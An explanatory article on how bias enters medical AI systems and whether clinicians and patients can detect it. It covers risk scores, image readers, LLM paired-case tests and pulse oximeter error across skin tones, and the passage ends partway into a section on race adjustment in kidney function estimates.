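# Clinician and patient feedback as a check on biased medical AI

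## Biased medical AI and the case for relying on its users to catch it

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns from the records of earlier patients to read scans, estimate a patient's risk, answer clinical questions or draft notes. Hospitals, insurers and health services use it. The earlier records, known as the training data, may include few patients from some groups or preserve the worse care that some groups received, and the software can then serve those groups worse. The doctors and nurses who work with such a system, and the patients whose care depends on it, can almost never inspect its training data. But they do know the patient's history and accent, and how the illness develops over the following week. Can they use that knowledge to catch the system's bias, and does anyone repair the system once they have?

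### The systems in use

Hospitals use four main kinds of clinical system, and each affects decisions about care by its own route.

- Image readers analyse X-rays, scans, photographs or microscope slides. They mark a suspicious spot or move a scan up the queue, and a radiologist or laboratory scientist then decides what it is.
- Risk scores turn a patient's record into a number, such as the chance of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). Staff act when the number crosses a threshold, or work down a ranked list.
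- LLM assistants run on a large language model (LLM), a system that reads and writes text. A clinician types in a question or hands over a record, and the answer feeds into the choice of a test or a drug.
- Ambient scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. A scribe need not recommend anything to matter, because the next clinician will treat the patient partly on the strength of that note.

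*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) draws on a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals. The most common use was ambient scribes, at 73% of hospitals, followed by risk scores for inpatients at 70%. About 55% used AI to help read images, and 54% used it for clinical decision support, which includes both LLM assistants and older predictive models. The share with any generative AI, the kind that writes text, more than doubled in a year to 77%. Hospitals that used AI had an average of nine of the sixteen uses listed in the survey, so a patient may well encounter several systems in a single stay.

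The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews only some medical AI. It has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), and apparently none is generative. Nearly 80% are imaging tools, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026). In August 2026 the FDA was still asking the public how it should regulate generative devices. LLM assistants and ambient scribes have therefore entered clinical use without FDA review, which leaves more of the checking to the people who use them.

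### How bias gets in

Bias in a medical AI is systematic error that falls more heavily on one group of patients than on another. Software that misses one pneumonia in ten in both men and women is inaccurate but not biased. If it instead missed one in twenty in men and three in twenty in women, it would be biased, even though its overall miss rate would be the same for equal numbers of male and female cases.

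Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, define bias slightly more narrowly, as systematic differences in accuracy or calibration between groups that differ in a protected characteristic such as race, sex or age. (A score is well calibrated if, among the patients given a 20% risk, about 20% fall ill.) The wider definition also covers groups not on such lists, such as people with a strong regional accent.

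Three more terms help describe where bias enters. The input is the patient data the system receives, such as measurements, images, record entries or recorded speech. The output is what the system returns, such as a score, diagnosis, alert, draft note or recommendation. The target variable is the quantity the developers trained the model to predict, which may differ from what its users care about.

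In a hypothetical asthma clinic, software scores each patient from 0 to 100, and a nurse visits everyone who scores 50 or more. Ana and Ben are equally ill, with four warning symptoms each, but Ana needs an interpreter.

Bias can enter through the input. Consultations through an interpreter tend to run out of time, so Ana's doctor writes down only two of her four symptoms. The model processes the recorded facts exactly as its developers intended, and it scores Ben at 60 and Ana at 30.

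Suppose instead that the notes are complete and the problem is the target variable. The developers wanted to predict severe attacks but had no record of attacks at home, so they trained the model to predict calls to the clinic's telephone line. People who need an interpreter rarely call, so Ana scores 30 again, even though the model predicts calls very well.

Bias can also enter after the scoring. Suppose Ben and Ana both correctly score 60, and an LLM turns each score into a recommendation. The LLM was trained on old letters, in which the clinic tended to send leaflets to patients with interpreters, so it recommends a home visit for Ben and a leaflet for Ana, who has an interpreter.

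Ana misses her visit in each case, but different people could find out why. Her doctor was in the room and might remember the two missing symptoms. Anyone who compared the two letters would see the leaflet. A doctor who knows how ill Ana is may be surprised by a score of 30, but nobody in the clinic can trace it to the telephone calls unless the developers disclose what they trained the model to predict.

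### Who sees what

The same division of knowledge holds in real hospitals, where four parties each see part of the system's work.

| | Training data and target variable | Input and output for one patient | The patient in person | Results across many patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Only if the hospital sends them back | No | In its own tests; after the sale, only what hospitals share |
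| Hospital's data team | Rarely, unless the hospital built the model | Yes, if the hospital keeps logs | No | Yes, if it also records outcomes and patients' groups |
| Clinician | No | The output, and much of the input | Yes | Own patients only, mostly from memory |
| Patient | No | Sometimes the output; seldom the input | Knows own body and history | No, unless patients compare notes |

How much a hospital's data team knows about a model depends on who made it. Richwine and colleagues found that 55% of hospitals with predictive AI had developed some of it themselves, compared with 29% of those with generative AI. These figures probably overstate how much the teams know, since the researchers think most "self-developed" systems are modified commercial ones.

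Clinicians and patients could in principle read about biases they cannot see for themselves. Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, note that the FDA's public summaries of authorised devices are among the few regulatory texts that hospitals and patient advocates can routinely read. But *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* cites a study of 692 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023, which found that 77.9% of the summaries gave no demographic data and 3.6% gave patients' race or ethnicity. A 2026 review of commercial radiology products, *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, found that validation studies, which test a product on patients it has not learned from, also often fail to disclose the patients' age, sex and race. A radiologist who suspects that a product does worse on older women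 may have no way to look up whether anybody tested it on them.

Patients are at a greater disadvantage, because some do not know that AI had any part in their care. *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*, an evaluation in the UK's National Health Service (NHS), includes in its interview plan a short explanation for patients who were unaware of it. Telling patients about the training data may not be enough either. In a 2026 US survey, *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, respondents preferred AI trained on a representative population. Yet they rated AI trained on disproportionately White, male and wealthy patients no lower than AI whose training data the survey did not describe. They may have assumed, reasonably, that undescribed data are usually skewed, or they may not have seen the skew as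 a warning.

### The argument in five premises

The case for relying on users to catch bias starts from the fact that they can observe the patient in person, which developers and data teams cannot do. The full argument needs five premises.

1. The flaw is visible to the people who use the system or whose care depends on it. In favour of this, they hold facts that never reached the software, like Ana's two missing symptoms.
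2. They recognise it as a flaw. Clinicians form their own view of a case, and an output that contradicts that view stands out.
3. They do not defer to the system. The clinician signs the order and answers for it, which is a good reason to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output despite evidence against it.
4. They report it. Hospital staff already report drug errors and faulty equipment, and a faulty score could go the same way.
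5. Someone pools the reports and repairs the system. Many hospitals may run the same product, so a single repair can reach all of them.

The check fails if any one of these premises fails. Even if they all mostly hold, many flaws can go uncorrected because some are lost at each step. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five steps succeeds for four in five of the flaws that reach it. Only about a third of the flaws (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) would get through all five steps and be corrected, and the other two-thirds would stay in the software.

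A good answer to this calculation is that a system has many users. If each of 500 clinicians has only a 1% chance of seeing a given flaw, recognising it, resisting it and reporting it, the chance that at least one of them does all four is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or over 99%. But this assumes that the clinicians miss the flaw independently. If a flaw cannot be detected at the bedside, none of the 500 will catch it. And if only one clinician reports a flaw, it looks like an odd case until somebody compares it with other cases.

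Developers do have methods for repairing biased models. Gadhoumi and colleagues reviewed 35 studies from before December 2022 in which researchers tried to reduce bias in clinical models. In three of them, researchers changed the target variable, which the asthma clinic would need to do if its model predicted telephone calls. In others, they rebalanced the training data or adjusted the scores separately for each group. Most studies reported success, but all of them tested their methods on past records rather than in live care.

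### What staff in one NHS Trust had noticed

Some clinicians say they have already caught flaws of this kind. In *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025) spoke to 28 clinicians, six AI developers and six administrators, all staff of one NHS Trust in the West Midlands of England. The Trust runs several public hospitals. Twenty-five of the 40 staff gave individual interviews and the rest joined focus groups.

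A biomedical scientist gave the clearest example, saying, "We discovered the AI under-reading certain cell abnormalities in minority populations". The scientist's team responded by double-checking everything. Laboratory staff are well placed to discover such errors because they can examine the same sample under a microscope, while a doctor with a risk score has no comparable check. A radiology specialist reported that an image reader caught typical tumours but missed rare or atypical ones, and guessed that its training data had included too few of them. Staff also said that voice-triage tools, which estimate from speech how urgently a patient needs care, flag too few patients with strong regional accents.

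Of the 40 participants, 16 mentioned misleading recommendations for minority groups and 12 mentioned poor performance on rare conditions. Fourteen mentioned checking outputs by hand for certain patients, which protects those patients but doesn't change the software.

The staff sounded confident that they would not simply defer to the algorithm. A senior nurse wanted to verify even serious alerts, because otherwise "it feels like I'm just blindly following an algorithm". Half the participants warned against overreliance or wanted human review before anyone acted on an output. Interviews can show that people hold this view, but they are weak evidence of what people do at the end of a long shift.

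Accounts of reporting were more mixed. One administrator said that the hospital logs every recommendation and whether staff follow, change or reject it, and investigates when errors recur. But clinicians worried that AI logs do not feed into the Trust's Serious Incident Framework, its process for investigating grave failures of care. A developer was unsure whether a triage system's misjudgment of a patient's urgency counts as a user error or an algorithm error, and wanted "an agreed protocol for flagging these incidents".

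Only one of the quoted accounts describes a repair. A developer recalled a system that had favoured elderly patients. The team noticed the skew, retrained the model on balanced data and got better accuracy, though the developer warned that bias can return unless the team keeps the data up to date. The developer mentioned no complaint from clinicians or patients. In this account the developers found the fault themselves, so it supports the claim that repair is possible more than the claim that users prompt it.

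These are recollections, and Nouis and colleagues did not test any of the systems the staff described. They had also listed bias as a theme before analysing the transcripts, so the particular examples are more informative than the fact that bias came up. They interviewed no patients, and 18 of the 58 staff they invited did not take part. Those who did may have had stronger views.

A second set of interviews from the same region found much less concern about bias. Cooper, Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, asked 20 general practitioners, nurses, pharmacists and geriatricians about a planned AI tool for patients with several long-term illnesses, using the invented case of a woman who needs an antidepressant. Fourteen worried that such a tool might be inaccurate, but only one raised bias. The two teams asked different questions, which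 may explain part of the difference, but experience probably matters too. Eighteen of these 20 professionals had used AI in health care little or not at all, whereas Nouis and colleagues recruited only staff with some exposure to it. If experience is the reason, many clinicians will start to look for bias only after they have used the system on patients for some time.

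## Errors visible in one patient and disparities visible only across many

Experience with a system helps clinicians catch its bias only if the bias is visible in the patients they see. A single-case error is a mistake that someone who knows the patient can recognise from that case alone, such as a draft note that lists a drug the patient has never taken. A group-level disparity is a difference in error or treatment between groups that people can see only by comparing many cases.

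Many flaws produce both an error visible in one patient and a disparity visible only across many. In the asthma example, Ana's doctor can recognise from her case alone that two symptoms are missing from her notes. But symptoms may be missing more often from the notes of patients with interpreters than from those of other patients, and the doctor could correct Ana's score without suspecting this. The laboratory team in the West Midlands did connect the errors they saw with minority patients, presumably because they had recognised enough single cases.

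Some disparities involve no recognisable error in any one patient's care. Suppose the asthma clinic's guidelines allow either a home visit or a leaflet for a patient who scores 60. If Ana, who uses an interpreter, gets a leaflet and Ben, who doesn't, gets a visit, both choices are defensible. The bias lies only in how often the software picks the leaflet for patients with interpreters. Ana and Ben are easy to compare because they are equally ill, but two real patients would differ in age, other illnesses and home circumstances, any of which might explain the choice.

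Other errors become recognisable only later. An AI image reader and a radiologist may both miss a small tumour. A year later, when the tumour has grown, a radiologist who looks back at the old scan may find the mistake, provided the patient returned to the same hospital.

Users sometimes identify a pattern from individual cases, as patients and surgeons did with the UK's liver transplant score. But in the best-known case of bias in a medical algorithm, researchers with a large dataset found the flaw, and the doctors using the algorithm had corrected very little of the bias.

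### A score that predicted cost in place of illness

US health systems used a commercial risk score to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied the score at one large academic hospital, using the records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. Unlike most outside researchers, they had access to the algorithm's inputs, outputs and target variable, and to data on what later happened to the patients.

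Obermeyer explained in an interview with the Commonwealth Fund, a US health foundation, that the hospital ran the algorithm three times a year. Patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically. For those between the 55th and 97th percentiles, the programme sent the primary care doctor details from the patient's records and insurance claims and asked whether the patient would benefit. The programme did not consider patients below the 55th percentile.

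At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than White patients with the same score.

To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers simulated a selection without the gap. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, one at a time, until the patients on either side were equally ill. Among patients who qualified automatically, the Black share rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

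The bias came from the target variable. The programme was meant to identify illness, but the developers had trained the model to predict the next year's health care costs. The model did not use race as an input. Sicker people cost more on average, so cost is a reasonable stand-in for illness, and the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind were all judged by how well they predicted cost. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a model that predicts cost accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap, including trouble getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and doctors who treat Black patients differently.

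No single score looked wrong, partly because the scores predicted cost well. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059, so a hospital that checked the scores against its bills would have found almost nothing wrong. The scores were also roughly right about illness, since people with high scores were ill. A doctor who looked up a Black patient with five chronic conditions would have found the high score they expected. To see a problem, the doctor needed to know that White patients with that score averaged about four conditions, and a difference of one condition is easy to attribute to ordinary variation between patients. The patients whom the algorithm had wrongly ranked lowest were even harder to notice, because the programme never asked doctors about anyone below the 55th percentile.

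### What the doctors' decisions corrected

The doctors had a chance to correct some of this, because they knew their patients, had the records, and made the final decision in many cases. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who entered the programme, 1.3% of the sample, with those whom other methods would have chosen.

| Way of choosing the same number of patients | Black share of those chosen | Share of the whole sample's active chronic conditions |
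|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions, ignoring the score | 29.2% | 7.6% |

Actual enrolment was only 0.9 percentage points better for Black patients than a random draw among people with similar scores, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing the sickest people within each band of scores would have gained 8.6 points, so the doctors achieved about a tenth of the possible correction. More surprisingly, the last column shows that the patients who entered the programme had no more chronic illness than randomly chosen patients with similar scores, although one would expect doctors to be good at finding the sickest patients.

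These figures reflect more than the doctors' judgement. They include patients who qualified automatically, and enrolment also depended on factors such as which practice a patient attended and whether they lived in a nursing home. Nobody had asked the doctors to look for bias. Trials in which researchers plant a bias can better isolate the clinician's part, but the hospital's records show actual decisions about patients, made by doctors who had the kind of knowledge that is supposed to make them a good check.

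The flaw was fairly straightforward to repair once someone had measured it. The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients nationwide. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a new target variable that combined health with cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. This account does not include any complaint from a doctor or patient.

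Even a good fix would probably not have raised the Black share to 46.5%, because that figure assumes perfect knowledge of who is ill. When the researchers trained their own models, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the model trained to predict cost and 26.7% under the one trained to predict chronic conditions.

### How many patients it takes to see a difference

The care-management score was hard to catch partly because its target variable was hidden, but a simpler flaw can be just as hard to see. If a model misses 10% of the cases of some disease in one group and 20% in another, someone would have to follow many patients to distinguish the difference from chance.

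Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula. It requires a choice of two risks. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference where none exists (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). For two groups of equal size, the number of patients with the disease needed in each group is

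(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ (0.20 − 0.10)² ≈ 196.

The 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. The middle bracket measures how much the two miss rates fluctuate by chance. The last bracket is the gap between those rates, and because the formula squares it, detecting a small gap takes far more patients than detecting a large one.

Only patients who have the disease count toward the model's miss rate. If 5% of patients have it, finding 196 cases in each group requires following about 3,900 patients in each.

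| Miss rates in the two groups | Patients with the disease, per group | All patients, per group, if 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 50% | 17 | 340 |
| 10% and 20% | 196 | 3,900 |
| 10% and 15% | 683 | 13,700 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,838 | 76,800 |

A doctor who sees 20 patients a day on 220 days a year sees 4,400 in all. If the model assessed every one of them, and one in ten belonged to the group it serves worse, that group would include 22 people with the disease, and the model would miss four or five of them. If it were as accurate for them as for everyone else, it would miss about two, but chance alone would still produce four or more misses in roughly one year out of six. The doctor therefore could not conclude much from four or five misses.

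Over the same year, the model would miss about 20 cases among the other patients, only because there are so many more of them. Most of the mistakes a doctor remembered would therefore involve patients from the group the model served better, and the doctor could wrongly conclude that it served that group worse.

With groups this unequal, the formula requires about 26,700 patients in total, and this doctor would need six years to see that many. The doctor would also need to learn and remember what happened to every patient, and keep using the same version of the software. In practice, a missed disease is often found at another hospital or never found.

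A doctor can ask for an audit on suspicion alone, without statistical proof. The first row of the table suggests that doctors could notice a severe failure, where the model misses half the cases in one group, within a year or so. But doctors looking for moderate gaps would also suspect fair models quite often, particularly if they watched for differences by sex, age, race, language and income all at once.

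Pooling cases makes disparities much easier to detect. Twenty such doctors would see 26,700 patients in under four months, and a hospital that recorded the model's outputs, the outcomes and the patients' groups could compare miss rates directly. Disparities affecting smaller groups would still be hard to detect. *KAISEN* (2026), which tests a method for auditing clinical risk models, simulated audits of a model with a true gap of five percentage points between two groups. The audit detected the gap 9% of the time with 500 patients per group, 73% with 8,000 and 88% with 12,000. None of the 78 patient groups in the benchmark data had 8,000 members. The median group had 308, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. For groups like these, an audit that finds no significant difference is weak evidence that the model is fair.

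### Race in X-rays

A doctor comparing groups must know which group each patient belongs to. Radiologists often don't, because they work from the image and rarely have information about the patient's race. Most have also assumed that an X-ray doesn't show a patient's race.

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that standard image models can identify a patient's race very well from medical images. They trained the models on images labelled with patients' self-reported race, and also tested them on images from other hospitals. They measured performance by AUC, which here is the chance that a model ranks a random patient of a given race above a random patient of another race. A score of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The models scored 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

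The researchers looked for an explanation of how the models predicted race that a human could check, but did not find one. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses did little better at 0.61. Covering up parts of the image made little difference. The study's preprint, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), reports that the models could still predict race after the team filtered out so much of the image that radiologists could no longer tell it was an X-ray.

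These models had been trained to recognise race, unlike the image-reading models used in hospitals. So the team also took a model trained only to detect disease in chest X-rays, froze everything it had learned, and added a new final step that predicted race from the model's internal representation of the image. It identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86. The disease model's internal representation therefore contained information about race, even though the model had not been trained to detect it. This does not prove that the model used the information when it diagnosed disease, but Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier work in which chest X-ray models wrongly labelled Black and female patients as healthy more often than White and male patients.

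A radiologist who reads an X-ray independently can see a pneumonia that a model has missed, but cannot see that the patients with missed pneumonias are all Black. The radiologist could correct a dozen such errors and regard them as unrelated, while the doctors on the wards, who do meet the patients, each see only a few of the cases. Banerjee and colleagues concluded that radiologists would not be able to tell if a model misclassified all Black patients, and that human oversight is "of limited use" in this situation. This is too strong as a claim about individual errors.

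Later work suggests that the finding depends on the type of data. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models trained on heart ultrasound videos predicted age and sex accurately but race poorly. Their race predictions appeared to rely on other characteristics that differ between racial groups. But Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, even though clinicians who read those numbers all day don't see race or ethnicity in them.

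### The same case with a different label

LLM assistants often receive the patient's race, sex or circumstances in plain words, but the clinician cannot see how the LLM would have answered if those words had been different.

Researchers can check whether a model treats demographic groups differently with a paired-case test. They write a case, change only the demographic details and compare the model's answers. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of LLMs that judge how urgently emergency patients need care, changes the patient's gender and name and keeps the complaint, vital signs, medical history, medications and allergies the same. Researchers can easily run this test on software, but not on a doctor's past decision, because the doctor saw only one version of the patient.

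In a 2025 study, Omar and colleagues gave nine LLMs 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 demographic versions, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the LLMs recommended a mental health assessment about six to seven times more often for some patients labelled LGBTQIA+ than for other groups. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. In *New Model, Old Risks?* (2025), Omar, Agbareia and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases and found no improvement over the older GPT-4o.

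A clinician who reads one of these recommendations may well consider it thorough. Smaller effects are even harder to notice. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, a 2025 test of ten LLMs, found that the odds of a recommended mental health assessment were 1.63 times as high for Black homeless patients as for the comparison group. If the LLMs recommended an assessment for 20 in 100 comparison patients, they would recommend one for about 29 in 100 Black homeless patients, and nobody could tell which nine recommendations were the extra ones.

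The shifts can be smaller still in the most recent of these models. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026) showed 705 dental X-rays to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, varying only the race and sex on the form. All three models changed some of their recommendations. GPT-5.4's treatment advice shifted most clearly for patients labelled Hispanic, whose recommended treatment was more invasive by 0.052 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to moving one patient in 19 up by one step, such as from a filling to a root canal. The researchers did not check which recommendations were correct, so they describe the result as sensitivity to demographic cues and do not call it clinical bias. They also found that the three models barely agreed on the diagnosis, and that the choice of model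 mattered more than any demographic label.

Many paired-case tests are open to a serious objection, because LLMs also change their answers for trivial reasons. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that adding a demographic phrase to otherwise identical cases changed 1,097 of 5,400 answers, or 20.3%. Yang, Levy and colleagues show in *Compared to What?* (2026) why such a figure needs a baseline. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 exam-style medical cases, the LLM changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they left the gender alone and only reworded a sentence, it changed its answer in 14.1%. They applied the same comparison to an earlier study of demographic and stylistic cues in medical cases, and only five of 120 tests remained statistically significant.

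This weakens the evidence from counts of changed answers more than the evidence from changes in a consistent direction. Rewording should push some answers towards more treatment and others towards less, and these changes should roughly cancel out over many cases, so they are unlikely to produce a sixfold difference in mental health referrals. Yang and colleagues' method detected a consistent gender bias when they applied it to a different task, guessing people's occupations from their biographies, so it does not attribute every difference to rewording.

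A doctor who distrusts an LLM's advice can retype the case with a different race and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the new wording may be the reason, as it was for about one case in seven in Yang and colleagues' experiment. If it doesn't, the LLM may still treat the two groups differently in one case out of 19. Asking the LLM directly whether it is biased is unlikely to settle the matter either. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) note that LLMs can pass tests that ask about prejudice directly, yet all ten they tested linked social groups with stereotyped traits when they had to match words to groups. This test may exaggerate the effect, since the models had no option to treat the groups alike. To learn whether an LLM's advice depends on race, the doctor would have to run hundreds of paired cases and compare them with reworded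 versions of the same cases.

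## Faulty inputs that clinicians can recognise

Doctors and nurses can check a system's inputs more easily than its advice because they produce most of those inputs. The software receives only a number or a missing value, but clinicians know that the patient's fingers were cold during a measurement, that the weight in the record is three years old, or that nobody ordered a test because the patient went home early.

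Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, cite a study in which the timing of a laboratory test order mattered more to a predictive model than the result did for up to 86% of tests. Doctors tend to order tests when they are worried, so a model can learn to treat the order as a sign of illness. If a hospital later adds the test to a standard set for every admission, risk scores may rise for patients nobody is worried about. Staff know the test is now routine, but the model lacks that information. For the same reason, a model may underestimate illness in a group for whom doctors order fewer tests.

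### Pulse oximeters and dark skin

A pulse oximeter shines two wavelengths of light through a finger. Blood that carries oxygen absorbs them differently from blood that doesn't, so the device can estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen. Melanin in the skin also absorbs light, and manufacturers have typically calibrated the devices on mostly light-skinned people, so readings for people with darker skin tend to be too high. Stanford's *How a Biased Medical Device Is Widening the Racial Health Gap* gives the example of a Black patient whose reading is 94% but whose true level is 91% or lower. Many hospital risk scores use oxygen saturation as an input, and a score that processes the 94% correctly will still rank this patient as healthier than they are.

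The oximeter does not show the error, but a second measurement can reveal it. An arterial blood gas test measures oxygen directly in blood from an artery, and intensive care units use it often. In spring 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital took in Covid-19 patients, many of them Black, from overflowing hospitals in Detroit. Michael Sjoding, a lung and intensive care specialist there, told the Salem Reporter he noticed that in patients with darker skin, the oximeter sometimes showed more oxygen than the blood test did.

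According to Practical Patient Care, Sjoding and his colleagues first wondered whether Covid-19, rather than a biased device, was the cause, and might have lost interest once their usual mix of patients returned. Then Sjoding read a Boston Review essay by the anthropologist Amy Moran-Thomas, who had become interested in oximeters when Covid-19 struck her family. She had found older research showing that the devices were less accurate on dark skin.

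Sjoding's team then searched the records for pairs of blood test and oximeter readings taken within ten minutes of each other. They counted how often the blood test showed a saturation below 88%, low enough for most doctors to intervene, while the oximeter showed a reassuring 92% to 96%. At Michigan this happened in 88 of 749 pairs from Black patients (11.7%) and 99 of 2,778 from White patients (3.6%). In older data from intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. "These results really surprised all of us," Sjoding said in the University of Michigan's *Racially biased oxygen readings could be putting patients at risk*.

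Gopal Allada, an intensive care doctor in Oregon, told the Salem Reporter that he and his colleagues had also suspected that skin colour affected the readings, but had no clear data on the scale of the problem. Mark Hamed, who ran an emergency department in rural Michigan, told Bridge Michigan that the evidence was "anecdotal", but that doctors had begun clipping the device to patients' ears to get better readings. This may have helped their own patients, but it did not alert other hospitals to the problem.

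The data analysis confirmed the suspicion, and it did not need many patients. Distinguishing 11.7% from 3.6% takes about 165 pairs in each group by the sample-size formula for audits, or somewhat more if several pairs come from the same patient. A busy intensive care unit could collect that many fairly quickly. A doctor relying on memory would struggle to notice the difference, because about 88 in 100 such readings from Black patients did not hide a dangerously low level, and cold fingers or poor circulation could explain the rest. Sjoding credits the university's data systems and told Vinson, in *U-M research uncovers bias in medical devices, driving FDA action*, that the team could not have done the research without rapid access to patient data.

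Doctors who know about the flaw can still find it hard to correct at the bedside. A doctor might order one blood test, see that it matches the oximeter, and trust the oximeter from then on. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of hospital patients in the US veterans' health system, found that a good match gave some reassurance about later readings in White patients but less in Black patients.

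Outside hospital there is usually no blood test to check an oximeter reading against. During the pandemic the NHS gave patients fingertip oximeters to use at home, and told them to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or lower and go to an emergency department at 92% or lower. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five of these models on 903 patients in 24 English intensive care units and measured each patient's skin tone with an optical instrument. On average, the devices read only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on darker skin. But many patients with low oxygen are close to the threshold, so a small error can push their reading above it. When the true level was 92% or lower, the devices showed more than 94%, a reading at which patients at home would not have been told to seek help, in 1.2% to 26.9% of measurements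 on lighter skin and 7.6% to 62.2% on darker skin, depending on the model.

Clinicians can also judge an oximeter reading against the patient's breathing. WHYY's *Pulse oximeters are less accurate for Black patients, study finds* describes how Sandra Looby-Gordon, a Boston physician, argued by telephone with a triage nurse in Florida that her son, who was very ill with Covid-19, needed a hospital bed despite a reassuring reading. But even doctors who could examine their patients do not seem to have routinely corrected for faulty readings. *Clinician behavior when skin tone affects test results* (Alsan, Einav and colleagues, 2026) examined 3.5 million visits to veterans' emergency departments from 2014 to 2018. If doctors had allowed for the device's error, they would have given Black patients more follow-up care than White patients with the same reading, but they gave Black patients less,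 including less supplemental oxygen. Unequal treatment for other reasons may explain part of this difference.

### The regulators' position on oximeters

The first reports of the problem appeared nearly 40 years ago, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. The FDA first warned about it in 2021, after the Michigan study, MedTech Dive reports. In January 2025 the agency published draft recommendations that manufacturers test oximeters across the range of skin pigmentation and label those that perform comparably. The draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), is non-binding and still marked "not for implementation". *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the final version is on the second-tier list of the agency's fiscal 2027 priorities, released in October 2026. The FDA publishes documents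 on that list only if resources permit.

Under the draft, the FDA would generally review new labels within 30 days if a manufacturer shows that an existing device works comparably across skin tones. Devices that do worse could stay in use, and hospitals own many of them. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Overdue Fix* argues that the approval route helped the flaw persist, because a manufacturer could get clearance by showing that a new oximeter was substantially similar to an old one.

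Manufacturers have begun to sell devices as suitable for all skin tones. Medtronic has announced FDA clearance for an oximeter processor designed for this purpose. Philips won clearance for a sensor in July 2026. Pennic (2026) reports in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* that the sensor's error across diverse skin tones is 1.6% by a standard measure called ARMS, the square root of the average squared difference between oximeter and blood test readings. However, Martin and colleagues found that ARMS does not adequately reflect how many low oxygen levels a device misses in each group, so a buyer would also need those miss rates.

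An independent UK review of equity in medical devices reported in March 2024. Its first recommendation was immediate action to make existing NHS oximeters safe to use across skin tones, including better guidance for patients at home (Patient Safety Learning). The UK regulator responded by asking applicants for clinical investigations to show how they intend to address bias, according to The Pharmacist. In January 2026, an editorial published with Martin and colleagues' study still called for regulation to catch up with the science (BMJ Group, 2026).

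### The race term in kidney estimates

Doctors could see the adjustment for race in kidney estimates on an ordinary laboratory report, whereas they needed a second measurement to see the oximeter's error. Laboratories estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood from a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. From 1999, the standard US formulas also multiplied the result for Black patients by a fixed factor, which was 1.159 in the 2009 version. The developers had found that Black participants in their studies had better kidney function, on average, than other participants with the same creatinine level. Many laboratories printed two results, one for African American patients and one for everyone else.

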